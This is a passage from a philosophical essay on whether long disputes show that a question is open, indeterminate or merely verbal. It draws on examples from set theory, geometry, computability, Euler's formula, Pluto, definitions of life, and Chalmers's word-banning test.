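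People may need new concepts to answer a question that was already perfectly clear. Wiles used new concepts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but they appear only in the proof, and the statement he proved is the one Fermat wrote down. While a dispute lasts, this situation is easy to confuse with one where the question's own concepts are faulty, because in both cases people are stuck until somebody thinks of something new.

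### The parallel postulate

Euclid's parallel postulate, in its modern form, is the axiom of geometry that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given line. Mathematicians found it less obvious than Euclid's other axioms and tried for about two thousand years to derive it from them.

Attempts to prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms couldn't have succeeded. This can be shown using only the points inside a circle, with "line" meaning a chord without its endpoints. Any two points lie on exactly one chord, as Euclid's axioms require. But given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without meeting the first, so the parallel postulate fails. If distance is suitably redefined, so that the circumference is infinitely far away, all of Euclid's other axioms hold. The parallel postulate is therefore independent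 of them, just as CH is independent of ZFC.

By the end of the nineteenth century, geometers had accepted all the geometries rather than look for a better axiom to decide between them. Shapiro quotes the philosopher Alberto Coffa, who thought this was apparently the first time that scientists had agreed to permanently keep several theories of one subject that contradict one another. Mathematicians now treat the geometries as theories of different kinds of space, so the parallel postulate is true of some spaces and false of others.

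Physicists still had to determine which geometry fits the space we live in. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, space near a massive body such as the Sun is slightly non-Euclidean, and measurements of light passing the Sun agree with the theory.

Before the nineteenth century, hardly anyone distinguished these questions. Someone who asked whether the parallel postulate was true was asking about physical space, and that question had an answer, although no proof could have revealed it. Two thousand years of failed proofs did not mean that "parallel" was a vague word. Set theory could split in the same way, as Gödel once expected, but it has no obvious equivalent of physical space that would give the continuum hypothesis an answer after the split.

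### Effective calculability

Logicians in the early 1930s called a function effectively calculable if a person could work out its values by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the usual conditions: the instructions are finite and exact, they give the result in finitely many steps, and following them takes no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication clearly meets these conditions. But the last condition wasn't exact, because nobody had said what counted as insight.

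People could show that a method existed without an exact definition of "method", because they could simply produce the method, but they needed the definition to show that no method existed. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann said that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find a method for deciding whether any given formula of basic logic is provable, and they expected to find one. To prove them wrong, someone would have to show that every possible method fails, which would require knowing exactly what a method is.

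Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on the λ-calculus, a formal system he had invented. In a letter of November 1935, he reported that Gödel regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In 1936, Turing gave a definition based on what a person does when calculating. The person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can see only a few at a time, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. His next step depends only on the symbols he sees and his state of mind. A simple machine could therefore do the same work. Turing then proved that his machines compute exactly the functions that Church's definition allows.

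Gödel accepted Turing's definition, though it picked out the same functions as the one he had rejected. Turing's argument that the definition fits what people had meant must have been what persuaded him. He later said, "We had not perceived the sharp concept of mechanical procedures sharply before Turing". On this view, the concept was already sharp before Turing defined it. He also thought that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept.

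Shapiro thinks the notion of computability was unsettled in the 1930s, and he gives two examples. The first is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could ever work out its value for inputs as small as 5 and 5, because the universe doesn't contain enough particles. It is computable by Turing's definition, but some mathematicians objected for years that a function isn't really computable if nobody could compute it in practice. The second is functions with no value for some inputs. On the modern definition, a program for such a function may run forever when there is no value, but the logicians Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley say it should report that there is none. Shapiro argues that nothing people had said or done by the 1930s decided between these two conceptions, and that the modern one won because it proved fruitful.

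Gödel's view seems right about the main case, which is functions that have a value for every input, calculated with no limits on time or paper. Church and Turing started from very different ideas and arrived at the same functions, which would be a strange coincidence if there had been nothing definite to find. But that doesn't show that the notion was definite in every case, and Shapiro's examples lie outside the main one. People who agree about which functions are computable can still disagree about what Turing achieved. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that Church and Turing picked out the right functions, but denies that Turing explained what computability is.

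Rescorla's reason is that Turing's machines work on symbols rather than numbers, so we have to say which symbols stand for which numbers. With a strange enough notation, a machine could solve the halting problem. If the numeral for n ended in 1 when the nth program halts and in 0 when it doesn't, the machine would only have to read the last digit. To rule out such notations, we have to require that people can compute which numeral stands for which number, but then we are using computability to explain computability.

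Turing's definition also settled Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that no method of the kind sought exists, and Hilbert and Ackermann removed their hopeful prediction from the 1938 edition of their book. The question had a definite answer, but people could not find it until the informal concept it relied on was made exact.

### Polyhedra with holes

Waismann thought that mathematical concepts have no open texture. Shapiro's main counterexample is the concept of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F always seemed to be 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

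The philosopher Imre Lakatos reconstructed the history of this formula in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue between a teacher and students. To prove the formula, the teacher imagines that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and neither changes V − E + F. The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face removed at the start gives 2.

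The students then produce counterexamples, including a picture frame made of four bars. The front and back faces of each bar slope, so neighbouring bars meet in a visible edge. The frame has 16 vertices (4 at each corner), 32 edges (4 around each corner and 4 along each bar) and 16 faces (4 on each bar), so the formula gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof fails at its first step, because one can't flatten a rubber frame after removing a single face.

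(A frame cut from a flat board is odder still. If we count its front as one ring-shaped face, and its back as another, it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. So it obeys the formula, as long as a ring is allowed to be a face.)

Some of the students say that a picture frame isn't a polyhedron. Others keep a broad meaning of "polyhedron" and restrict the theorem to solids for which the proof works. Some lose interest because they decide the notion is too messy for mathematics, and others look for a more general theorem that also covers the frame. Such a theorem exists. If no face is a ring and the solid's surface is in one piece, V − E + F equals 2 minus twice the number of holes through the solid. A frame has one hole, which gives 0.

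According to Shapiro, whether a frame was a polyhedron wasn't determinate before the question came up. Euclid had proved theorems about polyhedra without a definition that covered such cases, and the word's established use didn't cover them either, so mathematicians had to decide. He adds that it may be a bad question whether the later definitions captured what "polyhedron" had always meant, because "same meaning" isn't exact enough to compare uses centuries apart.

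Lakatos was more interested in how mathematicians make such decisions. In his account, they examine the proof to find the hidden assumption that the counterexample violates, and then build it into the theorem. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the students call polyhedra "Eulerian" if they obey the formula. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the new term turned out to mark an important class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. It also doubts that Lakatos's method of proofs and refutations is solely responsible for such changes.

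These two readings are compatible. Past usage didn't settle whether the frame was a polyhedron, but that doesn't mean every decision would have been equally good. The proof had shown which feature of a solid matters for the formula, which gave mathematicians a reason to draw the lines where they did. Once they had drawn them, Euler's claim was true of polyhedra in the narrow sense and false of polyhedra in the broad sense, and the only remaining disagreement was over which sense the word should have.

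In discussing CH, Feferman worried that any attempt to sharpen the concept of set would violate what the concept was about. The case of "polyhedron" shows that a gap in a mathematical concept can lead to better mathematics, though it doesn't refute him.

### A vote about Pluto

In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that seemed to be slightly larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it seemed Eris should be one too. In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it is no longer officially a planet.

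A draft from earlier that month had left out the last condition. It would have kept Pluto and added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's moon Charon, for a total of twelve planets. A vote could settle which definition to use because people who agreed on all the facts about Pluto could still prefer either one. A vote could not have settled Fermat's last theorem in 1900, because mathematicians would still have needed a proof.

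The International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote settled the official list of planets, but some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet. They study mountains, ice and atmospheres, and for that work a body's roundness matters more than whether it has cleared its orbit. This part of the dispute is about which classification is more useful, and it may well continue.

The end of a dispute therefore does not show that the question had an answer all along, because people may have chosen an answer rather than found one.

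### Life, water and jade

The dispute over how to define life hasn't ended, and people disagree about how it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* says that most people avoid the issue, which is harder for scientists who look for life on other planets or try to make it in a laboratory. When the two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars in 1976, one experiment gave results that looked like evidence of microbes. Another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that the soil contained no life. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, point out that this instrument wasn't meant to detect life, and that people treated it as a test for life because they relied on a biochemical definition. Later work suggested that it would have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

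Every definition of life so far seems to have counterexamples. If life is whatever has a metabolism, it is hard to exclude fire. Many researchers prefer to define life as a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, but a mule is alive and can't reproduce.

Cleland and Chyba think disputes over how to define life are inevitable until there is a general theory of living things. They compare people who try to define life now with people who tried to define water before chemistry. The latter could list water's observable properties, such as being wet, transparent and good for quenching thirst, and argue endlessly about which were essential, but thinking about the word would not have told them that water is H₂O. Cleland (2022), in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology*, adds that the alchemists were wrong to take water to be an indivisible element.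 If life is like water, then "What is life?" is an open question, and a long dispute over definitions is to be expected without a theory.

The comparison works only if life is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature rather than by human convention. Putnam used water as an example of a natural kind. Cleland and Chyba admit that life may not be one, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice.

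Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. It is impossible if "life" is the everyday concept. Psychologists have found that people don't classify things by definitions, and that they recognise typical members of a category faster than atypical ones, which is hard to explain if they are checking a list of conditions. So no definition is likely to match people's judgments about what is alive unless it arbitrarily ignores many of them.

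If "life" is instead a scientific concept, Machery thinks that different sciences will settle on different definitions. People who study computer programs that copy themselves and compete for memory have no use for a definition that mentions molecules. Those who search for life on other planets do care about molecules, and their probes can't wait long enough to see whether something evolves. Machery expects researchers within each science to agree eventually, but he sees no way to choose between the sciences. Counting as alive only what satisfies all the definitions, or whatever satisfies at least one, would just add another definition to the list.

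This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people once had different interests in ice, steam and drinking water too, and a single theory turned out to cover all three. Machery replies that living things may not form a single natural kind, because there is rarely only one useful way to classify things in nature. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future biology rather than a result.

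Jade shows how such predictions can fail. People once recognised jade, like water, by how it looked and felt. Cleland and Chyba mention that chemists later found two different minerals under the name, jadeite and nephrite. Before chemistry, nobody could have known that water would turn out to be one substance and jade two. "Life" may turn out to name one kind of thing, as "water" does, or more than one, as "jade" does, or it may turn out like "planet".

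### Putting Martin's claim into numbers

Martin thought that time would count against CH. As an illustration with invented starting odds, suppose that CH has a 50% chance of being indeterminate and a 50% chance of being open, that people never settle indeterminate questions, and that an open question has the same chance of being solved each year. Cohen finished the independence proof in 1963, 63 years ago. If the yearly chance is 1%, an open question has a 53% chance of lasting that long (0.99^63), so the probability that CH is indeterminate rises to 1/(1 + 0.53), or about 65%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the probability rises only to about 52%.

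The 1% figure has some basis in data. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found the dates of 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. A constant resolution rate of about 1% a year fitted the data as well as anything more complicated. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a similar analysis with data updated to 2020, in which half the conjectures were settled within 117 years of being posed, a rate of about 0.6% a year.

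We can test the method on Fermat's last theorem, whose answer we know. The table shows the probability of indeterminacy after each wait, always starting from even odds.

| Yearly chance of solving an open question | After 63 years (CH since Cohen) | After 357 years (Fermat) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.6% | 59% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 52% | 59% |

Someone who had used the 1% rate just before Wiles's proof would have been 97% sure that Fermat's question had no answer. This case alone doesn't refute the method, since at that rate about three in every hundred clear questions stay open for 357 years. People often mention Fermat's because it took so long to settle.

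The mistake would have been to start from even odds, because Fermat's claim is about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and hardly anyone thinks such claims are unclear. A 357-year wait at the 1% rate multiplies the odds of indeterminacy by 36, so someone who began with odds of one to a thousand would have ended with a probability of about 3.5%. Waiting can't settle the starting odds for CH, because they depend on whether the notion of an arbitrary set of whole numbers is definite, which is what Feferman and Gödel disagreed about.

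Open questions also don't all have the same chance of being settled in a given year. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, including ones that took 8, 24, 60 and 78 years to prove. Suppose half of all open questions have a 1% chance of being settled each year and half have a 0.1% chance. After 357 years, the probability that Fermat's question is indeterminate is then about 73% rather than 97%. If the question is open rather than indeterminate, after that long it is almost certainly one of the hard ones, so the more the difficulty of questions varies, the weaker the evidence a long wait gives for indeterminacy.

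The calculation also assumes that nobody settles an indeterminate question by decision, as astronomers did with "planet". If people were as likely to do that in a given year as to solve an open question, the length of a dispute would be no evidence about which kind of question it was.

### Effort and the choice of cases

The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of how hard people have tried to solve it. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), some had been "open" only because nobody remembered the solution. On Christmas Day 2025, a student posted a language model's solution to one problem, thinking it was the first time a model had solved a problem that no human had. Within hours, someone pointed out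 that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems marked as open. The team had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Scientific American likewise describes most of the help that language models had given with these problems as a kind of literature search. Erdős had stated other problems on the list unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

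So a single list of old unsolved problems contained badly stated questions, neglected questions, questions with forgotten answers and hard questions. No one could have told these apart by age alone.

Suppose a problem is fifty years old but only five people have seriously attempted it, each with a 1% chance of success. Their failure multiplies the odds that it is indeterminate by only 1.05, however old the problem is. The effort spent on a problem can also rise or fall suddenly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture had stood for eighty years, and most mathematicians believed it. The refutation used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has since stopped working on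 them because he sees no point in competing with AI.

Hisano and Sornette give another reason to doubt that the rate is constant. The number of mathematicians has grown enormously since the nineteenth century, so a problem now gets more attention in a year than it used to. They also suspect that their list omits many conjectures solved within a few years or decades, since these rarely become famous. If so, the true rate for ordinary conjectures is higher than 1%. But that wouldn't justify using a higher rate for a famous problem, which is famous partly because it has resisted many attempts.

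CH is a special case because settling it requires a new axiom, and there are too few comparable cases to estimate how often mathematicians agree on one. The best comparable case is Luzin's problem about projective sets, where roughly sixty years passed between Luzin's pessimistic prediction and the proof that large cardinals settle the problem. The starting date for CH is also uncertain. If we count from 1878, when Cantor first stated CH, instead of 1963, the 1% rate gives a probability of about 82% instead of 65%.

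Estimating the rate accurately from such lists is also circular, because we would already need to know which of the unsolved questions have answers. Hisano and Sornette treat their 84 unsolved conjectures as clear questions that nobody has answered yet. If some of them are indeterminate, the clear ones are getting solved faster than the estimate suggests, and a long wait is stronger evidence of indeterminacy than it seems. If we leave out the unsolved conjectures, we keep only questions that people managed to answer, and the estimated rate is too high.

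## Tests for whether a dispute is about words

The age of a dispute is weak evidence of what keeps it going, but we can also ask the people in it what they would still disagree about if they couldn't use the disputed word. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turns this question into a test for whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that people disagree only because they understand a word differently.

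### Banning the word

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes a group arguing over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, it moves so that the trunk is always between them and its belly always faces him. James told the group that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round it. If they mean being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he doesn't.

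James settled the argument by finding two meanings, but that can be difficult, and Chalmers's method doesn't require it. We ban the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence the parties still disagree about, and whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. If we find one, the dispute isn't only about the word. If we can't, it probably is.

If we ban "go round" in the squirrel case, the parties have nothing left to argue about. They agree that the man was north of the squirrel and then east of it, and that its belly faced him the whole time. People also argue over whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995, was a murderer. If we ban "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, which a dictionary can't settle. If they came to agree on that, they would also agree on whether he was a murderer.

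The method of banning the disputed word also works when nobody can define the word. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood and that other fish don't. The naturalist Linnaeus disagreed with him about the word "fish". We don't need an exact definition of "fish" to see that they agree about the animal once we ban the word.

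Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. Some philosophers think people can have free will even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do, and others deny this. If we ban the term "free will", some pairs of opponents will still disagree about whether people whose actions are determined could deserve blame. Chalmers suggests P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson as an example. Other pairs may agree about how much blame would be fair and disagree only about whether that is enough to call people free. Chalmers thinks this may be true of J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom.

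Chalmers recommends numbering the answers to "What is X?" questions. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. We call these definitions freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ban plain "freedom". They may then find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₁ or freedom₂. Or they may agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ involve, and disagree only about which one is *really* freedom. Chalmers thinks that nothing important would then depend on the answer, unless they were interested in language, and that caring about it for its own sake would be a kind of fetish.

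This seems right if the two people agree about everything else, including which kind of freedom is worth having. But people who have argued for decades rarely agree about that much, so the numbering is more useful for finding the remaining disagreement than for showing that there is none.

### What the ban can miss

Some words have no neutral replacement. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning that word would leave speakers unable to state their moral disagreements, even though those disagreements might be real. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. He thinks it is rare in a language as rich as English and happens only with words for especially basic concepts.

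The continuum hypothesis (CH) may be one of these rare cases. If we ban "set", someone who accepts CH and someone who rejects it can restate their dispute in terms of real numbers and ways of pairing them off. But "any pairing whatever" is as much in dispute as "any set whatever". If we also ban talk of pairings and collections, they can't state CH. This would be true whether CH were an open question or indeterminate, so the method doesn't help us decide which it is.

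A dispute can also be partly verbal. Suppose two neighbours argue over whether a dog is dangerous. One thinks any dog that has bitten someone is dangerous, and the other counts only dogs that have bitten without provocation. They also disagree about whether the dog bit the postman. If we ban the word "dangerous", they can still argue about the postman, so the dispute isn't wholly verbal. But if they learn that the dog bit him after he kicked it, one will call the dog dangerous and the other still won't.

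Banning one word may not be enough. People who stop arguing about free will and start arguing about moral responsibility may be using "responsibility" differently. If they are, we have to ban that word too. At some point we have to recognise a real disagreement without help from the method. Chalmers accepts this, and offers the method as a rule of thumb rather than a definition.

Banning the disputed word doesn't separate ambiguity from indeterminacy, which is the test's most important limit for our purposes. If we ban "decapitate", the people arguing about the two-headed man agree that he had two heads and now has one. If we ban "fruit", the cook and the botanist also agree about the tomato. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what each person meant by the word before the argument began. The cook and the botanist each had a meaning in mind that settles the case, but the people arguing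 about the two-headed man may never have chosen one.

### Different definitions of the same thing

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that two people who define a word differently are often still talking about the same thing.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam argued that they were nevertheless talking about different substances, H₂O and XYZ. So people's beliefs about water don't determine what "water" refers to. People use the word for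 the stuff in their own lakes, and for anything else of the same kind, even if they don't know what makes it the same.

Kripke made a similar argument about gold. We could discover that gold isn't yellow and has only looked yellow because of an optical illusion. This would be surprising, but it wouldn't be a contradiction, and it would be one if "gold" meant "a yellow metal". Fool's gold also looks like gold without being gold. So the properties we use to recognise a substance needn't be part of what its name means.

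Other people also help determine what a speaker refers to. Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because he used the word for whatever tree the experts call by that name.

If this is right, people can define a word differently and still disagree about the same thing. The two chemists of 1750 who disagreed about whether water is an element may have defined "water" differently, but they were talking about the same stuff. Chalmers's method gives the same result. If we ban "water", the chemists can still disagree about whether anyone could split the liquid in a particular glass into two other substances.

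But a dispute can be about words even when both sides use them to refer to the same thing. Chalmers imagines that the people arguing about the squirrel both use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. If the community uses the phrase in only one way, both sides mean the same thing by it and one of them is wrong. They are still arguing about words, since they could settle the matter by asking how other people use the phrase. The chemists couldn't have settled their dispute that way, because nobody in 1750 knew what water is made of.

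The argument about water also requires the things people call by a word to share an underlying nature. Putnam noted that jade turned out to be two minerals, and he allowed that a word's samples might have so many different structures that only their surface features would matter. "Weed" seems to be like this. If two gardeners disagree about whether clover is a weed, laboratory tests can't settle the matter, because weeds have no common structure. If one gardener defines a weed as any plant that nobody sowed and the other as any plant that harms the crop, they are talking about different classes of plant. And if neither has thought about a harmless plant that nobody sowed, it may be indeterminate whether that plant is a weed.

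Even a common nature may leave some cases undecided. Heavy water has the same chemical formula as most tap water if we ignore that its hydrogen is a heavier form, but drinking enough of it is harmful. The samples that people pointed to as water in 1750 don't determine whether heavy water is the same kind of stuff, because that depends on which similarities matter, and people had never had to decide that.

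Before we conclude that people with different definitions share a subject, we need some reason to expect a common nature. Whether we have one for "life" is disputed, as in Machery's objection to Cleland and Chyba. For sets, as Clarke-Doane noted, an argument from a common nature doesn't seem available.

### Essentially contested concepts

People who argue about democracy also appeal to samples. They point to the French Revolution, or to a long history of revolts and reforms, and claim to be carrying on what was valuable in it. But these events have no hidden chemical structure that could show who is right. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that such disputes can go on for ever without being confused. He gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

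- The concept is evaluative, and credits something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, although people judge it as a whole.
- People can reasonably rank these parts in different orders of importance.
- What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some understanding of their standards.
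- All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
- It is plausible that the competition between them helps to preserve or develop what was good in the example.

Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary sport, a little like skittles, that has no points or judges. The "champions" are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and others for height, swerve or spin. Every team learned the game by imitating the same earlier players, but each thinks something different made those players great. Each team's supporters call it "the champions".

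Democracy fits the conditions fairly well. It can mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens take an active part in politics. A country may do well on one of these and badly on another, so people who agree about every detail of its constitution can still disagree about how democratic it is.

Gallie insists that these disputes are genuine, although no argument can end them. He answers the objection that there is nothing to argue about unless some general principle could decide who is right by describing a supporter who is wavering between two teams. A brilliant performance by the fast bowlers makes this supporter see more clearly what he had always admired in the original players, and he changes sides. The same performance impresses supporters of the other teams, who recognise it as a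 reason to change sides but not a sufficient one. Gallie also admits that differences of attitude, which nobody can logically justify, lie behind the supporters' preferences.

The wavering supporter shows that an argument can have some force without being able to end a dispute. It is less clear that all the teams are playing the same game. Gallie admitted that his first five conditions would also fit a thoroughly confused concept, so he added the last two. But a common origin doesn't guarantee a common subject. Rugby and association football both grew out of the football played in English schools, and two people who argue over which is *real* football may be having a verbal dispute. The last condition would exclude more of these cases, but it is hard to check. Gallie left open whether competition over the word "democracy" improves democracy or just adds to the conflict between its rival supporters.

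In *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, Väyrynen criticises the idea that this pattern has something special to do with values. Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet his second, third and fourth conditions. Väyrynen replies that "painful" meets them. Suppose one illness causes short bursts of intense pain, and another causes slightly milder pain that never goes away. Which is more painful depends on how we weigh intensity against duration. We can reasonably disagree about the weighting, and new circumstances may give us reasons to change it.

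Väyrynen says that someone who denied that pain is bad would probably be mistaken, but wouldn't have misunderstood the word "painful". This is his answer to the objection that the word is evaluative because pain is bad. His other examples don't depend on this answer. Economists say that money serves as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and something may do one of these jobs well and another badly. Biologists use several criteria to decide which animals belong to the same species. Coyotes and wolves can interbreed, but we count them as different species.

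According to Väyrynen, words like these produce such disputes because they measure several things at once and nothing fixes how much each counts. This differs from vagueness because people can dispute the weights even in cases that aren't near any borderline. The disputes can also end. If a hospital is short of painkillers, the doctors may agree that constant pain does more damage to a patient's life, and give duration more weight when deciding whom to treat first. How long people go on arguing seems to depend more on the stakes than on whether the word is evaluative.

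This is a good objection to treating "essentially contested" as a full explanation of why a dispute lasts. According to Väyrynen, people who argue about justice might disagree about at least four things: what "just" should count as in the present discussion, what the word means in general, what justice is, and which features of an arrangement make it just. All four could fit Gallie's pattern, but they call for different arguments. If anything, the objection supports Gallie's claim that the disputes are genuine, because the doctors plainly have something worth arguing about.

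### Using a word to argue about the word

If two people mean different things by a word, it may seem that they can't really disagree when one says "yes" and the other says "no". Philosophers have often reasoned in reverse, arguing that because two people clearly disagree, they must mean the same thing. One example is Moral Twin Earth, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's variation on Putnam's Twin Earth story. A different property causes people there to call things "good" than causes us to. If "good" worked like "water", we and they would be talking about different things. But if one of us argued with one of them about whether an action was good, the disagreement would seem real.

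Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the inference that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. People can disagree about something that neither of them literally says. For example, one person says there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another answers, "No, there are two." On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are true. They still disagree, because the first person also conveyed that there is *only* one.

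We can convey something about a word by using it. The linguist Chris Barker imagines a visitor at a party asking what counts as tall in this country. The host looks at the physicist Richard Feynman, whose height they can both see, and says, "Feynman is tall." The visitor learns nothing new about Feynman's height, but he learns how people there use "tall".

In Barker's example there is already a local standard to report, but Plunkett and Sundell are more interested in cases where people are trying to set one. Suppose two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but in their kitchen nobody adds more spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy. Each cook is using the word to argue for how it should be used, which Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. They give the same explanation when people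 who know all about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and victories disagree over whether he was an athlete. The dispute may be about whether a horse deserves the kind of recognition we give athletes.

A dispute about words can still matter. Chalmers distinguishes verbal disputes from *merely* verbal ones, in which nothing of interest depends on the word. A great deal may depend on what counts as torture or murder, for example. His method of banning the disputed word can help us see what is at stake. If councillors arguing about whether chess is a sport stop using the word "sport", they can still disagree about whether a chess club should get public money.

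Another test is to make sure that nothing depends on the word and see whether the dispute continues. Suppose the cooks agree that either of them may add pepper, whatever they call the chili. If they were negotiating, they should lose interest in "spicy" and start arguing about the pepper. The people arguing about Simpson would still care about the knife if the law renamed the crime. But a question can be pointless without being verbal. Nobody has a reason to care whether the number of odd digits in the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even, but that number is one or the other.

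Philosophers disagree about how common metalinguistic negotiation is. Plunkett and Sundell think it is everywhere. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* objects that competent speakers would then have to be blind, on a massive scale, to what they are saying, since the cooks, for example, think they are talking about the chili. This is a serious objection to the claim that negotiation is everywhere, but it is weaker in cases like Secretariat's, where the parties already agree about all the ordinary facts and it is hard to see what they could be arguing about other than how to use the word.

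Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that a dispute about values doesn't require negotiating over words, and that such a negotiation isn't enough to produce one. The chili example illustrates part of this, since the cooks could agree to call it "medium" and still disagree about how it ought to taste. Rast, in *Value Disagreement and Two Aspects of Meaning*, accepts that disputes about values can be disputes about meaning, but denies that people negotiate these meanings. He treats these disputes as ordinary ones about what a general term means, and appeals to arguments like Putnam's. On this view, one side could be wrong about the meaning of "good", as people were once wrong about water, but it isn't clear what would fix the meaning of "good" as H₂O does for "water".

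Plunkett and Sundell don't need to win all these arguments to make their main point. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they say that we can reject the quick inference from real disagreement to shared meaning without proving that a particular dispute is a negotiation. This seems right. We also can't conclude that people have nothing to disagree about just because they use a word differently.

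### Vagueness as ignorance

All these tests assume that a vague question differs from one whose answer we don't know. Timothy Williamson denied this in his 1994 book *Vagueness*. He thinks that there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, and an exact number of grains that turns a collection of sand into a heap, but that we can't know what they are. If he is right, "Is this man tall?" has an answer even in a borderline case.

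Williamson's argument starts from the contradiction that follows if we say a vague statement is neither true nor false. Suppose that "Tom is tall" is neither. If Tom is tall, the statement is true. It isn't true, so Tom is not tall. But if Tom is not tall, the statement is false. It isn't false, so Tom is not *not* tall, which contradicts the first conclusion. People who believe in truth-value gaps usually reply that one of these steps fails for vague statements, but the steps look sound, so they need to explain why one fails.

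He also explains why we can't find the boundary. Suppose the boundary for "tall" is at 1.80 metres, and someone correctly judges a man of 1.8005 metres to be tall. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary might have been at 1.801 metres, and she would have made the same judgment and been wrong. She was right by luck, so she didn't know that the man was tall.

The main objection is that nothing seems able to fix the boundary at an exact height. Nobody chose 1.80 metres, and people don't use "tall" differently just above and just below it. The difference between H₂O and other liquids could fix the boundary of "water" even though speakers knew nothing about it, but men don't divide into two natural kinds at any particular height. Williamson replies that the way people use a word does fix its boundary, though the connection is too complicated for anyone to work out. He adds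 that nobody has a full account of how use determines meaning even for words that aren't vague. This is a fair defence against the charge that his view is impossible, but it gives little reason to believe that our untidy use of "tall" picks out a single millimetre.

Even if Williamson is right, we can keep the distinction that matters for long disputes by asking what a question's hidden answer would be about, instead of whether it has one. Chalmers imagines two people who accept Williamson's theory and argue about whether a man is tall, although they agree about his exact height. On their view, one of them is right. But if we ban the word "tall", they have nothing left to disagree about, and learning the answer would tell them something about the word but nothing more about the man. By contrast, learning which twin committed the murder would tell the family what one of the twins did.

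### What each explanation predicts

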